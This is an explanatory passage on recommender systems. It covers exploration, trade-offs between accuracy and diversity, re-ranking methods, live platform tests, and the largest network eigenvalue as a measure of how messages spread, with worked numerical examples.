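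Users can also choose when to explore. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built a feed that uses a language model to show users what dominates it and offer options such as a surprise. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users explored an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat with the system themselves. The political news readers described earlier gained no variety from sliders, but they had no button to request it. It is unclear whether people would keep pressing such a button at home.

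### Does exploration pay for itself?

There are three arguments for exploration. It produces data that improve later recommendations, which the Facebook Watch test supports. It also finds audiences for new items, which the growth in views of new content at Pinterest partly supports. Finally, users who discover new interests come back more often, which Chen and colleagues' live tests support. But the best results come from carefully chosen items, and the evidence for random exploration is much weaker. Companies are also more likely to write up the systems they decided to keep.

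Even if exploration benefits the platform, the users who try uncertain items may not be the ones who gain from it. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) points out that someone who tries an uncertain option bears all the harm if it turns out to be bad, while the information helps many later users. On Facebook Watch, engagement rose 0.28% among people who saw no exploratory videos, thanks to data from other people's feeds. Giving everyone a similar share of exploration would be fairer, but some users tolerate less of it. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds in past data that the benefit levels off or declines at very different points for different people, and *UnifiedRL* (2024) warns that too much exploration can drive users away.

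Deliberate exploration may sometimes be unnecessary. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) shows mathematically that if users are varied enough, a system that always picks the item it estimates to be best can learn what it needs from their differences. Ben's clicks on opera could correct the system's estimate of how much Ana likes it, provided their tastes are related.

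A more serious objection is that nearly all these gains are forms of engagement. People who watch more and return more often may be enjoying themselves, but the audit of X described earlier found that a feed built on predicted responses can amplify posts that clash with users' values. Optimizing for engagement also favours a particular kind of exploration. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that on Pinterest, light contact with many categories predicts less frequent return, once the amount of content seen is taken into account, while deep exploration across categories predicts more frequent return. This is a correlation, but a platform that acted on it would try to develop a few strong new interests in each user instead of showing them a little of everything.

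Items that are new to a user may be popular with everyone else. In Chen and colleagues' offline comparison, rewarding new topics did not make the recommended items less popular overall. If Ana and Ben have both missed the same hit series, recommending it to both widens each feed but makes the two more alike, as in the earlier example of four people and four topics.

On Facebook Watch, exploration spread views more evenly across subtopics, which is a gain in aggregate diversity. Mahajan and colleagues did not report shares separately from other engagement, so we can't tell from their test whether viewers passed the less familiar videos on to others.

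## When accuracy and diversity conflict

The Google experiment that gave extra reward for topics new to the user made lists more diverse but less accurate on past data. Such a loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, or perhaps nobody has yet found a system that does better on both.

### The Pareto front

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Take four invented recommenders, with both goals scored from 0 to 1:

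| System | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.35 |

B dominates D, so a platform with only these two goals has no reason to use D. The other three form the front. Moving from A to B raises diversity by 0.20 and lowers accuracy by 0.10, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the platform values.

A front covers only the systems that someone has compared. If a new system scored 0.42 and 0.45, it would dominate A, B and D, and the loss that seemed necessary in moving from A to B would turn out to come from a fault in A. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) points out that some earlier papers on fairness showed that a new method dominated its rivals without working out how far that method still was from the best possible trade-off. The same caution applies to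 diversity, where much of the argument over whether it conflicts with accuracy is about whether today's systems have already reached the best possible trade-off.

### What a weighted sum can miss

The usual way to pursue two goals is to combine them into one score:

w × accuracy + (1 − w) × diversity

Varying w when training a system, or when choosing among systems, traces out the front. With w at 0.9, A scores highest at 0.38, compared with 0.31 for B and 0.26 for C. With w at 0.5, C scores highest at 0.50.

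But B never scores highest. A and C tie at 0.35 when w is 0.75, and B scores only 0.325 there. On a graph of diversity against accuracy, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which has a diversity of 0.50 at an accuracy of 0.30. If B's diversity were 0.60, it would lie above the line and score highest for any w between about 0.67 and 0.80. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like B unsupported. A platform that tried only weighted sums could conclude that it had to choose between two extremes, even though a compromise was available.

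A tutorial, *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), describes an alternative called the weighted Chebyshev method, which can reach such points. It takes the best available score on each goal, here 0.40 for accuracy and 0.80 for diversity, and picks the system whose largest weighted shortfall from those scores is smallest. If shortfalls in accuracy count four times as much as those in diversity, the largest is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C, so the method picks B. A platform could also choose the most accurate system with a diversity of at least 0.40.

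### Re-ranking a list of five

A platform can add diversity without retraining its recommender, by reordering the list that comes out of it. The classic method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for cutting repetition in search results and text summaries. It builds the list one item at a time. In the version that *QD-Rec* (2026) uses for recommendations, each step adds the item with the highest value of

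γ × relevance − (1 − γ) × similarity to the most similar item already on the list

When γ is 1, this is the ordinary ranking.

Suppose Ana's recommender has five candidate posts. Two posts on the same sport have a similarity of 0.9, football and tennis posts have 0.4, and the opera post has 0.1 with everything else. With γ at 0.5, the scores are as follows, with the winner of each round in bold:

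| Post | Relevance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football 1 | 0.9 | **0.45** | | | |
| Football 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.05 | **−0.05** |
| Tennis 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | **0.15** | | |
| Tennis 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Opera | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.10** | |

The second football post drops once the first is on the list, and the second tennis post drops a round later. Opera moves up from fifth to third. The top three posts now cover three topics instead of two, and their average relevance falls from 0.80 to 0.63. With γ at 0.7, the top three would be the same as in the ordinary ranking but in a different order.

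A determinantal point process (DPP) instead scores the variety of a set of items as a whole. Two items with similarity s score 1 − s². If two football posts have a similarity of 0.9, they score 0.19, while a football post and an opera post with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. Practical versions combine this score with relevance.

Both methods use fixed relevance scores and choose a different list from the one that maximises them, so they always lose some predicted relevance. To improve both accuracy and diversity, a platform has to make better predictions.

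### Two ways to spread a score

*Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues, 2008) does this by combining two processes from physics. Both run on a network that links users to the items they have collected, rather than to one another.

Suppose Ana has collected only one film, a comedy. Ben has the same comedy and a hit. Cara has both of those and an obscure documentary. Dan and Ella have only the hit. The system can recommend either the hit or the documentary to Ana.

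The first process, ProbS, shares out a fixed amount, here 1 unit that starts at the comedy. It splits the unit equally among the comedy's three owners, then splits each owner's third equally among that owner's films. The hit gets 1/6 from Ben and 1/9 from Cara, or 0.28 in all. The documentary gets only 1/9, or 0.11, from Cara.

HeatS, the second process, uses averages. The comedy starts at 1 and the other films at 0. Each user gets the average of their films' values, which is 1/2 for Ben, 1/3 for Cara, and 0 for Dan and Ella. Each film then gets the average of its owners' values. The hit gets 0.21, because Dan's and Ella's zeros lower its average, while the documentary gets 0.33.

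ProbS therefore favours popular items and HeatS favours obscure ones. The two differ only in what they divide by, so one formula covers both. The score that item α receives from a collected item β is

W = [1 / (k_α^(1−λ) × k_β^λ)] × Σ 1/k_j

where k_α and k_β are the numbers of users who have each item, the sum runs over users who have both, and k_j is the number of items that user j has. Setting λ to 1 gives ProbS and setting it to 0 gives HeatS. In the example, the documentary comes first whenever λ is below about 0.34.

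Zhou and colleagues hid 10% of the links in data from Netflix, the music site RateYourMusic and the bookmarking site Delicious. They chose the λ that ranked the hidden items highest on average. The table gives the improvements over ProbS, the most accurate of the four single methods they tested.

| Measure | Netflix | RateYourMusic | Delicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen λ | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
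| Average rank of hidden items | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| Hidden items in the top 20 | 16.5% | 10.8% | −6.0% |
| Difference between users' lists | 28.5% | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Novelty | 28.8% | 17.2% | 61.7% |

On Delicious, a different λ would have improved all four scores.

On Netflix, the number of films that two users' lists of 20 had in common fell from about 8.9 to about 5.7. Novelty, the average of log₂(users / owners) over the recommended items, rose enough that a typical recommendation went from a film that about 28% of users had to one that about 19% had. These were still popular films. HeatS on its own put fewer of the films hidden for testing in the top 20 than a random list would have, so recommending obscure films did not help in itself. ProbS favoured popular films so much that its accuracy suffered, and adding some HeatS corrected that.

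Neither diversity score measures the variety within one person's list. If each user got twenty obscure films of a single genre, and the genre differed from user to user, both scores would be high. The comparison also predates modern neural recommenders, which may need less correction. Researchers are still extending the approach. Peng and An (2025), in *HI-Series Algorithms*, combine diffusion methods with ordinary collaborative filtering and say this breaks the trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

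### When Ana will watch only one film

Another explanation for the conflict is how researchers define accuracy. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people use only a few of the items they are offered.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that Ana wants a romance tonight and a 30% chance that she wants an action film. She would enjoy half the films in the genre she wants, but the recommender can't predict which half. She would enjoy none in the other genre. The recommender can show her four films.

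| List | Expected number she would enjoy | Chance that she would enjoy at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 romance | 1.4 | 66% |
| 3 romance, 1 action | 1.2 | 76% |
| 2 romance, 2 action | 1.0 | 75% |
| 1 romance, 3 action | 0.8 | 61% |

She'll watch only one film, so the chance that the list contains at least one she would enjoy (the second column) matters more than the number she would enjoy. A mixed list gives her the better chance, although an all-romance list maximises the number. A fourth romance helps only if she wants a romance, dislikes the first three and likes the fourth, which has a 4% chance of happening. An action film in its place has a 15% chance of helping.

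The earlier example of football and opera stories had the opposite answer because Ana's next click was going to be exactly one of the twenty stories. The stories' chances therefore added up, and the best list contained the ten likeliest. The hit ratio for a single hidden choice works the same way. The fourth romance is redundant because Ana would have been equally happy with another romance on the list, but the hit ratio doesn't measure that.

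How much diversity is best depends on how much the films within a genre vary. Peng and colleagues show that in several cases, as lists get long, each genre's share becomes proportional to its probability raised to some power. For Ana, this gives:

- 50% romance if each film in the right genre has the same fixed chance of pleasing her
- 60% if their values are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum
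- 70% if the values follow an exponential distribution
- 84% if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), in which a few films are far better than the rest

In the exponential case, the value of the best of *a* romances grows roughly as log *a*, so one more romance adds about 0.7/*a*, and one more action film adds about 0.3/*b*, where *b* is the number of action films. The two gains are equal when the ratio of *a* to *b* is 7 to 3. In the heavy-tailed case, it is better to keep searching Ana's favourite genre, because the next romance might be exceptional.

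This argument fits a film site better than a social feed. Someone who reads most of the fifty posts in a feed gets value from nearly all of them, so the second and third football posts are less redundant. Still, when values are spread evenly, the 60/40 mix stays close to the best one until Ana watches almost two-fifths of a long list. The model also assumes that she wants only one genre at a time and does not value variety for its own sake. Peng and colleagues therefore don't claim that a uniform feed is best for people who read everything.

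### Better predictions and fewer blockbusters

If weak predictions push recommenders towards hits, better predictions should spread attention more widely. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix released in that time. None of the changes was designed to favour titles by popularity.

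Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, measured concentration as the sum of the titles' squared shares. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. Plays moved from the most popular 5% of titles to those in the middle, while the least popular half hardly gained. The researchers argue that a recommender favors hits when it has too little data about other titles, and that a better one needs less data. Even a better one can do little with titles that almost nobody has watched.

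The extra plays may have been slightly less satisfying on average. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell a little, as did the share of positive ratings, although both totals rose. The experiment also did not measure variety of subject.

A recommender can become more accurate while its recommendations become less diverse. In *Leave No One Behind*, Li and Zhou (2025) compared five recommenders that use data about friends with versions that ignore it, on three datasets. Friends' data raised accuracy in all 15 comparisons and lowered coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in users' lists, in 12 of them. On Yelp, DiffNet's top 100 recommendations included 14.1% of the users' choices hidden for testing, compared with 12.5% without friends' data, but its coverage fell from 40% to 17%. This is direct evidence for the earlier premise that social data narrows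 recommendations, at least in aggregate.

Li and Zhou then recovered part of the lost coverage. They first trained the version without friend data and measured how similar each user's vector was to the average of their friends' vectors. They then trained the social version with a penalty for departing from those similarities. With this penalty, DiffNet's coverage on Yelp rose to 27% and it found 14.3% of the hidden choices, so the ordinary DiffNet had not reached the best possible trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

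As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while diversity kept rising. MMR and a DPP also increased diversity on Yelp, but they greatly reduced accuracy.

### A large loss in a live test

The clearest evidence of a real conflict comes from pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture. One of its aims is to broaden their tastes. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) tested two DPP filters on about 400,000 users for ten days. Each filter chose 60 varied items from the 1,000 retrieved by the app's recommender. One also took personal relevance into account, while the other considered only variety.

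| Group | Click rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Variety and relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The diversity score is higher when the app offers categories, venues and genres that a user has not tried before. It rose by 12% and 15%, while the click rate fell by 37% and 46%. That is a large loss of clicks for the gain in diversity, and the score doesn't show whether users tried anything new.

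These filters may not have achieved the best available trade-off between accuracy and diversity either. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give relevance more weight and look for better compromises. The app also sorted its final list by popularity. If it sorted all 1,000 candidates this way when there was no filter, as the description suggests, the group without a filter saw the most popular candidates, and some of the lost clicks were due to lower popularity rather than greater variety.

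Before the live test, an offline check predicted smaller falls in relevance, of 24% and 27%. That check used the recommender's own measure of how well items matched each user, so it did not depend on hidden choices. Tests that do depend on them tend to overestimate the fall.

### Why logged choices count against unfamiliar items

A hidden-choice test counts an item the user has never come across as a miss, like the bakery in the earlier list of places to eat. Suppose Ana would like four posts on a list of ten football posts, and four on a list of five football and five opera posts, two of each. She has already come across and clicked on three-quarters of the football posts she would like, but only a quarter of the opera posts. If all those clicks are in the hidden data, the football list scores three hits, while the mixed list scores an average of two, 1.5 from football and 0.5 from opera.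 By this measure, diversity reduces hits by a third, although Ana would like both lists equally.

The test is biased against unfamiliar items rather than variety, so it would not penalise a varied list of hits. Popular items are often hard to avoid even without a recommender, as *Recommender Systems* (Lü, Medo and colleagues, 2012) notes, so the test favours the suggestions that people need least.

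Zhou and colleagues found that the more accurate algorithm depended on which Netflix links they hid. When they hid links at random, the hidden films were on average 4.5% of the way down ProbS's ranking and 10.2% of the way down HeatS's. When they hid only links to films with fewer than 100 owners, the figures were 27.9% and 26.2%, so HeatS was more accurate.

Tian's simulations show when the error becomes severe enough for a list of popular items to beat a perfect recommender. In the version closest to data from the games shop Steam, where popular games were more likely to enter the record, the perfect system won every run on precision and 85% of runs on NDCG. It won only 5% on recall, the share of hidden choices found, and none on a score based on the position of the first hit. When the simulation instead gave items overlapping audiences, as real genres have, the perfect system won almost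 every time. The bias can therefore reverse a comparison, but it doesn't always, so a measured loss of accuracy may be real.

A live test avoids the problem because users can respond to items they had never seen. *DRanker* (2026) describes a live test of a new ranking model at Disney+. The version that raised engagement the most, by 0.48%, had slightly lower accuracy on past data. This was one result among four versions, and the versions did not differ mainly in diversity.

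### Losses that change with time

Other recent live tests found small gains on both goals. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a test on Kuaishou of a system designed to recover interests hidden by biased data. The system raised a diversity score by 0.097% and improved retention, with no loss of immediate engagement. In *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026), a new method for retrieving candidate videos raised likes, shares and similar responses by 0.08% and the diversity of what users engaged with by 0.30% over seven days.

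A short test can make diversity look harmful to a platform when a longer test would show a benefit. When Pinterest removed the step that diversifies its home feed, users saved more posts on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than before. Time spent was down by more than 2% after the first week, according to a sysdesign-wiki summary of an April 2026 post by the company's engineers. The engineers add that the usual feedback loop then narrows the feed further.

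The French test's losses were far larger than any reported from Pinterest. But the test lasted only ten days, and young people who had rarely been offered theatre might need longer than that to start booking it.

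## The largest eigenvalue as a measure of spreading capacity

The diversity scores in those tests describe what a platform shows people, not what people pass on to one another. Training a recommender for spread requires a measure of how easily a message travels through a network. A common choice is λ1, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. It comes from epidemic models, where it helps determine whether an infection dies out or takes hold.

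### Three people in a row

Suppose Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Cara, but Ana and Cara have never met. Their adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair who know each other:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cara** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of them starts with one copy of a message. In every round, they send each contact all the copies they received in the round before. A person's new count is the sum of their contacts' old counts, so multiplying the old counts by A gives the new ones. The counts for Ana, Ben and Cara go from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 1), (2, 2, 2), (2, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 4). The total doubles every two rounds, so λ1, the average growth factor per round, is √2, or about 1.41.

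An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) by A gives (0.71, 1, 0.71), which is 1.41 times the original list. The original list is the leading eigenvector, z, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Its entries show how central each person is. Ben has the highest entry because he has two contacts. In a larger network, having high-scoring contacts also raises a person's score.

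If Ana and Cara meet, all three have two contacts and λ1 rises to 2. In any network where everyone has *d* contacts, λ1 is *d*. If some people have more contacts than others, λ1 is at least the average number of contacts and at most the largest. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives the upper limit.

### When a message dies out

The susceptible-infectious-susceptible (SIS) model describes illnesses that people can catch repeatedly, such as norovirus. Applied to a message, "infectious" means that someone is currently passing it on. They pass it to each susceptible contact at rate β and forget it at rate δ, after which they can pick it up again. If pᵢ is the probability that person i is infectious, then

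dpᵢ/dt = β(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ − δpᵢ

The first term is the rate at which i picks up the message from contacts, and the second is the rate at which i forgets it. When hardly anyone has the message, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1. Replacing it with 1 leaves a linear equation for the whole network:

dp/dt = (βA − δI)p

Here p is the list of everyone's probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves p unchanged. Along the leading eigenvector, multiplying by A is the same as multiplying by λ1, so that part of p grows at the rate βλ1 − δ. Every other part grows more slowly or shrinks faster. The message therefore dies out if

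β/δ < 1/λ1

and 1/λ1 is the epidemic threshold. If β is 0.6 and δ is 1, the growth rate is 0.6 × 1.41 − 1 = −0.15 when the three people are in a row and 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.20 when they all know one another. In a group this small, chance would soon end the message anyway, so the equation is more useful for large networks.

Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this threshold in 2003, using a model that Hoang and Nguyen (2026) restate in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) extended the result in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* to a wide family of models, including ones in which people become immune. In all of these models, the network affects the threshold only through λ1.

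The version with immunity suits a social network better, because most people share a post only once. If everyone has 50 contacts, λ1 is 50 and the threshold is a 2% chance of passing the post to each contact. This matches the break-even point in the earlier example, where each reshare brought a post to 50 new readers.

For posts that people share only once, being below the threshold guarantees that the average cascade is small. Let β be the probability that a person passes something to a given contact, and let n be the number of people in the network. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié prove in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that if βλ1 is below 1, a cascade that starts with one person reaches at most √n / (1 − βλ1) people on average. For a million people and a βλ1 of 0.5, that is 2,000 people, or 0.2% of the network.

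A post can be above the threshold and still not spread widely. In a ring where each person knows only their two neighbours, λ1 is 2, so the threshold is 0.5. With β at 0.6, a post still reaches only four people on average, including the first, even if the ring contains a million. Each person who receives the post from a neighbour can pass it to only one new person, so the first failure ends the spread in that direction.

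### What one more connection does

Adding an edge never lowers λ1. For an undirected network, λ1 is the maximum of 2Σxᵢxⱼ, where the sum runs over connected pairs and x is any list of numbers, one per node, whose squares add up to 1. The leading eigenvector z gives this maximum. A new edge between i and j adds 2zᵢzⱼ to the value at z. No entry of z is negative, so that value cannot fall, and the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. Hoang and Nguyen use the same reasoning to show that a network's λ1 is at least as large as that of any community within it.

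This also gives a quick estimate, 2zᵢzⱼ, of how much a new edge raises λ1. For an edge between Ana and Cara, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the true rise is 0.59. *Reliability Maximization in Uncertain Graphs* (Ke, Khan and colleagues, 2019) explains that for one-way links such as follows, the estimate multiplies two different scores, one for each end of the link.

The edges with the highest estimates join people who are already central, and they score far above edges that bring in somebody on the periphery. Adding a connection also never lowers λ1, so the measure doesn't reflect that every extra follow competes for space in a feed.

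### A star and two closed groups

A star is a network in which one user, the hub, is connected to n others, called leaves, who have no other contacts. Its λ1 is √n, so a star with 10,000 leaves has a λ1 of 100. A network of the same size in which everyone has 100 random contacts has the same λ1, but posts spread very differently in it.

Suppose each person shares a post once, with a 2% chance of passing it to each contact, which is twice the threshold for both networks. In the random network, a post that doesn't die out early reaches about four-fifths of the population. In the star, a post that starts at the hub reaches about 200 leaves and stops. One that starts at a leaf has a 2% chance of reaching the hub, so it reaches about five people on average. If the hub stops sharing, leaves can't reach each other. Draief and colleagues point out that a star has no threshold, since the number of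 people reached rises smoothly with β.

The star's high λ1 makes more sense in the SIS model, where the hub can forget a message and catch it again from one of the leaves it infected. When Wu and Chockchowwat simulated that model, a star-like network had the highest λ1 and the fastest early spread, and they treated the gap between that network and real ones as room for improvement. A more star-like network may not be an improvement for posts that people share only once.

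In a network of two separate groups of 50 people, where everyone knows everyone else in their own group, λ1 is 49. Adding one friendship between the groups doubles the number of people a message can reach, from 50 to 100, but raises λ1 only to about 49.02. Adding the last missing friendship within a single group of 50 raises its λ1 twice as much, from 48.96 to 49.

| New friendship | Rise in λ1 | Rise in average reach |
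|---|---|---|
| Last missing one within a group of 50 | 0.04 | Less than 0.01 people |
| Bridge between two groups of 50 | 0.02 | About 5 people |

The last column assumes that people share once, with a 10% chance of passing the message to each contact. The bridge raises average reach only from about 49 people to 54, because the message usually fails to cross it.

The contrast is sharper when the groups differ in size. If one has 51 people and the other 49, λ1 is 50 and its eigenvector is zero outside the larger group. The estimate 2zᵢzⱼ for a bridge is then zero, and the actual increase in λ1 is about 0.0006. A recommender that ranked new connections by their effect on λ1 would recommend every missing connection within the larger group before any bridge.

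### Bridging opposed groups on Twitter

In *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016) compared methods for choosing new edges, including one based on λ1. They used ten sets of tweets about disputed subjects such as gun control and Obamacare, linked users who retweeted one another, and split each network into two sides. Their controversy score is high when a random walk along the retweets tends to end at prominent accounts on the side where it started, and low when it often ends at prominent accounts on the other side.

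Adding edges chosen to raise λ1 or to shorten paths through the network did not reduce the controversy score much. Choosing edges between prominent accounts on opposite sides reduced it more. Garimella and colleagues expected this because only their methods were designed to lower the score. The comparison therefore shows that raising λ1 and lowering the controversy score are different goals, but it provides little evidence about how well λ1 measures spread. The score is also calculated only from the network's structure, so a lower score would not prove that people had become less hostile.

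λ1 does not always count against bridges. In a simplified case, Garimella and colleagues showed that the best single edge between two opposed stars joins the two hubs. Raising λ1 leads to the same choice. With 100 leaves in each star, that edge lifts λ1 from 10 to 10.51, far more than any other edge would. Each hub already knows everyone on its own side, so the only central person left to meet is the other hub. Real political networks have many prominent accounts per side, with plenty of missing links among them, and one side is usually more tightly connected. This probably explains why λ1 chose poorly on the Twitter data.

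Ke and colleagues tried λ1 on another task, raising the probability that a message from one chosen person reaches another. On a network from Last.fm, ten new edges chosen for λ1 raised that probability by 0.09 and took under four minutes to compute. Testing every possible edge and adding the best one each time raised it by 0.32 but took 4.7 days. When they considered only edges near the two people, the λ1 method's gain rose to 0.20. Their own method, which looks for the likeliest paths between the pair, raised the probability by 0.33 in under a minute. Choosing edges by λ1 is much faster than testing every edge, but a method designed for the task can also be fast.

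### Why stories on Digg stopped early

Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, tested the threshold against real cascades on Digg, a site where people voted for news stories and saw what their friends had voted for. They followed 3,553 stories that reached the site's front page in June 2009 through a network of 279,634 users with 1.7 million links.

A few users had very large followings, and λ1 was about 170, which puts the threshold at 0.587%. The average of about six followers per user would on its own suggest a threshold of about 1/6, or 17%. In simulations where each voting friend gave a user a separate chance to vote, cascades began to take off near 0.587%.

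Among users with one friend who had voted for a story, 1.3% voted for it themselves. That is more than twice the threshold, so the stories should have spread widely. But most reached fewer than 0.1% of active users through the chain of followers starting with the submitter. Only the news of Michael Jackson's death reached about 5%. Standard epidemic models predicted cascades roughly ten times larger than the real ones.

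The main reason was that seeing a story repeatedly hardly made people more likely to vote for it. If ten friends each gave a user an independent 1.3% chance of voting, the user would vote 12% of the time, but the real figure was about a tenth of that. Repeated exposure was common, since 63% of the people who saw a story through friends had more than one friend who voted for it. When Ver Steeg and colleagues changed the simulation so that only the first exposure counted, the cascades shrank to about the size of the real ones.

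The threshold hardly changed in the new simulation, because few people have seen a story twice when it has just begun to spread. λ1 was therefore a reasonable guide to whether a story could take off, but a poor guide to how far it would spread.

Shuffling the links while keeping each user's number of followers and friends lowered λ1 from about 170 to 108. The real network had the higher λ1 because it was more clustered, with tight groups in which people saw the same stories from several friends. But above the threshold, simulated cascades were slightly smaller on the real network, even when every exposure counted, because stories tended to stay within groups. Making a platform's network more clustered could therefore raise λ1 while reducing how far posts travel.

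All the stories had reached the front page, so the data leave out those that failed early. Readers also became less likely to vote once a story had about 100 votes. By then it was usually on the front page, and its supporters had less reason to help it. Repeated exposure might matter more on a site where people share things to show what they think.

### A network's score may come from a few people

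λ1 can describe a small part of a network. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012), in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, generated a network of 100,000 people with an average of ten contacts each. Its λ1 was 18.5, almost entirely because of one hub with 323 contacts. The second-largest eigenvalue came from another hub. The largest one whose eigenvector spread across the network as a whole was 15.3.

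With δ set to 1, the threshold 1/λ1 was 0.054. Just above this threshold, an infection persisted around the hub, but β had to rise to roughly 1/15.3, or 0.065, before the infection reached a substantial share of the population. Adding contacts to the hub would have raised λ1 further but made little difference to anyone far from it.

To detect this, Goltsev and colleagues add up the fourth powers of the entries of z. The sum is 1 if one person has all the weight and 1/n if n people share it equally. In a large star it is about 0.25, because the hub holds half of the squared weight. The sum was small in all seven real networks when every link counted equally. But when they weighted links between scientists by how much each pair had worked together, λ1 in two of three networks mostly reflected a single pair of close collaborators. A platform that weighted friendships by the number of messages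 could have the same problem if two people messaged each other constantly.

In *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading*, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2018) found that in most real networks the leading eigenvector is concentrated either on the largest hub and its contacts or on the most densely connected core. These findings can be reconciled because a core can contain enough people to pass the fourth-power test and still be a small part of the network.

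One remedy is to compute λ1 for each community separately. Hoang and Nguyen did so for 369 people in the English town of Haslemere, using data on physical contact between them. The whole network had a λ1 of about 6.3, while its eight communities ranged from 2.6 to 5.0. They simulated an infection strong enough to persist in six of the communities on their own but too weak to persist in the other two. It persisted in all eight because the links between communities kept reintroducing it. Separate scores show which communities are weakly connected internally, but they leave out the links between communities.

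### Ideas that need several exposures

The SIS model gives each exposure the same chance of success, regardless of earlier exposures. On Digg, the second exposure was much less likely to succeed than the first. For a risky or demanding idea, such as joining a protest, the second may be more likely to succeed, because people wait until several friends have gone first.

Threshold models describe this second case. In the version by the sociologist Duncan Watts, which *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reviews, people adopt an idea once a certain fraction of their contacts have. Suppose the fraction is 10%. One adopter is enough to persuade someone with eight contacts, since one is 12.5% of eight. If a recommender gives the same person four more contacts, one adopter is only 8.3% of the total and no longer enough. The added contacts raise λ1, but the idea may now stop at this person.

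If everyone in the two groups of 50 needs two adopting contacts, an idea cannot cross a single friendship between the groups, even after everyone in one group has adopted it. Clustering helps such an idea spread because it lets several friends reach the same person. According to the review, rewiring a network to remove clustering makes the average cascade smaller in the threshold model. Higher clustering can therefore help an idea that needs several adopting contacts, though it can slightly hinder a news story. On Digg, higher clustering went with a higher λ1.

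For ideas of this kind, *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (2017) replaces λ1 with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that also includes how easily each person adopts an idea. To use it, a platform would have to estimate this for every user, and the estimates could differ for every idea.

### No content in the matrix

λ1 depends only on who is connected to whom, so Prakash and colleagues can suggest using the same threshold for diseases, product adoption and software patches. This generality is a strength of the theory, but for a recommender it means that λ1 is the same whether people share careful reporting or hoaxes.

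The usual matrix also treats every connection as equally active. A platform could replace each 1 with the rate at which messages pass between two people, or build a separate matrix for each topic. Ana's friends might often pass on football posts but rarely posts about taxes, so the two matrices would have different eigenvalues. In an approximate analysis, *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025) finds that the plain contact network's leading eigenvalue and eigenvector determine the threshold only if infection rates (here, the rates at which messages pass) do not vary too much. But for most pairs of users and most topics, a platform would have very few shares from which to estimate a rate.

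### Counting routes that do not turn back

Part of the error in λ1 comes from counting messages that return to their sender. If Ana has just passed a post to Ben, passing it back reaches no one new, but the rounds of copying at the start of this section include it. In a network where everyone has three random contacts, λ1 predicts an SIS threshold of 0.333. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, found by simulation that it is about 0.545. The standard correction, which accounts for infected people tending to have infected contacts, gives 0.5. With 100 contacts each, the λ1 prediction and the corrected one would differ by only about 1%, so this error matters mainly in sparse networks.

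The non-backtracking eigenvalue is based only on routes that do not go straight back. It is 1 for a ring, which correctly implies that a post spreads without limit only if every person passes it on. It is 0 for a star, because a post that goes from a leaf to the hub to another leaf can go no further without turning back.

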